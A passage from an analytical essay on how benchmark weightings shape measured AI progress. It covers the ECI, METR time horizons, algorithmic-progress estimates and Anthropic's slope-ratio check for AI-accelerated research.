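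GPT-4 was the frontier model of its day, so there's no good reason to leave it out. But its score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and a score of 121 would make the speed-up about 1.6-fold. Reasoning models improve faster in every version of this calculation, but how much faster depends heavily on GPT-4.

### Swapping the whole scale

Researchers have planned a direct test of the ECI's weights at least once. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It measured how many ECI points the models in those papers were behind the best ones available at the time. In the median paper the gap was 10.45 points, and gaps grew by about 4 points a year.

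Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a plan to compare their results under three other weightings of the ECI's five groups of benchmarks. One gave each group equal weight, another used only coding and mathematics, and a third used only knowledge and writing. They don't report the results in the paper, and they say they don't claim that their findings hold under every weighting. The planned test used only rank correlations, so even if they had reported it, it wouldn't have shown how much the growth of the gap depends on the weights.

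They did replace the ECI with two other scales, the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two answers. Arena ratings and ECI scores correlated at 0.93 across 53 models. On the Arena scale, the median gap was 94 points and grew by about 29 points a year. ECI and Arena points aren't comparable, so I compare growth as a share of the median gap, which was 39% a year on the ECI and 30% on the Arena scale. The gap was also positive and growing on the Artificial Analysis index.

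A different finding did change with the index. Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at papers that tested a weaker model when its developer had released a stronger one from the same family at about the same time. The stronger model led by a median of 112 points on the Arena scale, but the median lead on the Artificial Analysis index was zero. The median lead on the ECI had to be positive because they used the ECI to pick the stronger model. They don't know what caused the ties that made the Artificial Analysis median zero.

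Such comparisons are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of weights, because the scales also differ in their tests, their statistical methods and the models they score. Arena ratings were available for 64% of the papers and Artificial Analysis scores for 55%, so the sample of papers changed with the scale too.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows how much growth rates can differ between skills. METR originally measured time horizons on software and research tasks. For this study, it estimated how long people would need for each task in nine benchmarks from several fields, then calculated models' time horizons at a 50% success rate.

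| Domain | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | 16× |
| METR's software and research tasks, since 2024 | About 4 months | 8× |
| Tesla's self-driving system | About 20 months | 1.5× |

The headline rate depends on the kind of average as well as the weights. If mathematics and self-driving each get half the weight, averaging their doublings per year gives 2.3, a gain of 4.9× a year. Averaging their doubling times gives 11.5 months, a gain of only 2.1× a year.

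These are growth rates for time horizons, not compute multipliers, and they include gains from larger training runs. They are also rough. METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It used a different method for self-driving, and it describes any individual benchmark's result as fairly noisy. For mathematics contests, estimating from overall scores showed faster growth than using question-by-question data, probably because some early 2024 models were missing.

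Weights can matter far more for the level of an index than for its growth. Models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or web pages than for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar pace. If half the weight moved to a skill with a horizon 50 times shorter, the geometric mean would fall about sevenfold while its growth rate would hardly change. Someone asking when AI will be able to do a whole job needs to know the level as well as the growth rate.

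The range from 1.5× to 16× covers only skills that people have chosen to measure. METR notes that the benchmarks leave out most of what managers and nurses do, and suspects that designers choose fields where they expect progress soon. If so, the slowest skills probably aren't in the basket, and the true lower bound could be below 1.5×. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes METR's tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

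Changing the tasks within a domain is a milder test. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing those models again, which guaranteed part of that agreement.

### Weights and the other sources of disagreement

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more than the growth of time horizons does. Ho reviewed them for Epoch AI and found error bars that together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess is 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×.

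The estimate based on predicting text is 3× a year, and the main estimate based on many benchmarks is 6×. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the choice of skills, because the two studies also cover different years and models, use different statistical methods, and differ in whether they include any gains from post-training. Estimates vary just as widely when the skills stay the same.

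To check their benchmark-based estimate, Ho and colleagues looked for cases in which a newer model was more capable than an older one with a similar training budget. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Using the slope from their main estimate, 0.168 capability units per unit of log compute, the lowest gain corresponds to 1.8× a year, the median to 11× and the highest to 14,000×.

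| What changes | Yearly multipliers | Same tests throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Which pair of models to compare at a fixed budget | 1.8× to 14,000× | Yes |
| Which capability threshold to follow (MIRI) | 2× to 30,000× | Yes |
| Which LLaMA family supplies the slope | 4× to 20× | Yes |
| Which older model's loss to match | 1.7× to 4.1× | Yes |

Ho thinks the main problem is a shortage of good data. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so researchers often fit a trend to only a handful of AI models. Benchmarks also saturate too quickly to cover long periods. Ho accepts Whitfill's point that some of the statistical models wrongly assume all laboratories have equally good methods.

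Some of the spread also comes from how training compute is defined. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if we count only DistilBERT's own training, but there is no saving if we include BERT's training, which DistilBERT required.

Ho raises one problem about weights. If developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks rise faster than performance on other tasks, and an index built from them overstates progress. He guesses that this should make people only slightly more sceptical of high estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, though he wishes he could be more precise.

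No published study isolates the effect of weights on a rate of algorithmic progress. The closest is a test in which Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and found that frontier capability rose by 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. If the slope stayed at 0.168, the ends of that range would give yearly multipliers that differ by a factor of 3.5. But the slope would probably change too, since the LLaMA models' scores come from the same fit. Deliberately changing the mix of skills could also have a larger effect than dropping benchmarks at random.

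A proper study would train models with an old method and a new one, at several amounts of compute, and measure a separate multiplier for each skill. The researchers could then vary only the weights. Davidson and colleagues list multipliers by benchmark, as such a study would, but their list covers individual techniques and draws on papers that weren't designed for this purpose. Until someone runs such a study, we can't tell how much of the gap between 3× and 6× comes from the weights.

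### Looking for self-acceleration

AI developers have a particular reason to care about these trends, because an index of capability might climb faster if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates its research, and the company now uses an index trend as part of the evidence.

The measure appeared in April 2026 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) built its own version of the ECI, which its later reports call the AECI. An unofficial online guide to the card explains the method on a page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Anthropic picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another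 to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint, according to the guide's overview. A simplified example shows why it can vary so much. Suppose scores had been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model then comes out 5 points above the old trend. If the later line simply joins the breakpoint to the new model t years afterwards, then

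slope ratio = 1 + 5 ÷ (14 × t)

The ratio is 1.7 with a breakpoint six months earlier and 3.1 with a breakpoint two months earlier. The new model is 5 points above the trend in both cases, but the line is steeper when those points are spread over a shorter period.

In the card, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by andsoitis, Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods to stress-test the result. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Because nearly solved benchmarks have little weight, a few hard ones can largely determine the score. Outsiders can't try other weights because most of the benchmarks are internal.

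A steeper trend also doesn't show what caused it. A larger training run could steepen the trend without any algorithmic progress, and a good idea from a human researcher could also steepen it. Anthropic attributed the steepening to specific advances that its staff had made without significant help from AI, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

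Anthropic's reports now regularly include the trend. Its report on Claude Opus 4.8 lists a section on the AECI trajectory within the assessment of AI research ability. Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026 with an AECI of 162.1. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that this score is on the steeper line that began with Mythos, not the older one. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

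That judgement seems reasonable, since a company can investigate who or what produced an advance, which an index doesn't show. But Mowshowitz objects that models have saturated the company's other tests of autonomy, so the decision rests largely on impressions. If so, outsiders have little hard evidence besides the slope ratio, and the choice of breakpoint alone can more than double that ratio.

### Reporting more than one number

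The simplest alternative to a single figure is a range. "Between 2× and 10×" is true of year 1 for every set of fixed weights, but a range this wide helps forecasters little, and many readers would just take the middle of it. It also helps to separate the range due to weights from the range due to measurement error, because better data can reduce measurement error, but people who need AI for different things will still want different weights.

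Another option is to publish a separate multiplier for each skill, such as 10× for coding and 2× for recall. This keeps all the information and lets each user apply their own weights. But researchers need enough models with known compute to estimate a curve for every skill, and the separate estimates will be noisier than a pooled one. With twenty skills, people can also quote the highest or lowest figure to argue that progress is fast or slow. Gringras and Salahshoor chose this approach for a related problem. They reported how far a tested model lagged because of its age, its tier within its family, and missing details about the test, and left readers to weight the three. Anyone who wants to apply weights to individual papers has to ask Gringras and Salahshoor for the data.

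A publisher can also calculate the index under several named weightings. For year 1, equal weights give 4.5×, and weights based on US employment give 2.3×. Readers can choose the figure closest to their needs without calculating anything. The publisher still decides which weightings to offer and can leave out any that give awkward results. Registering the list in advance makes omissions visible, as it did in *Frontier Lag*, but readers still don't have the missing results.

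Indexes for single domains have a similar advantage, and they can pick up changes that a general index would miss. To check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber ECI and found a major advance in exploit development, the ability to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. But this index also has a weighting problem, because an attacker must first find a weakness, and most of the benchmarks don't test that.
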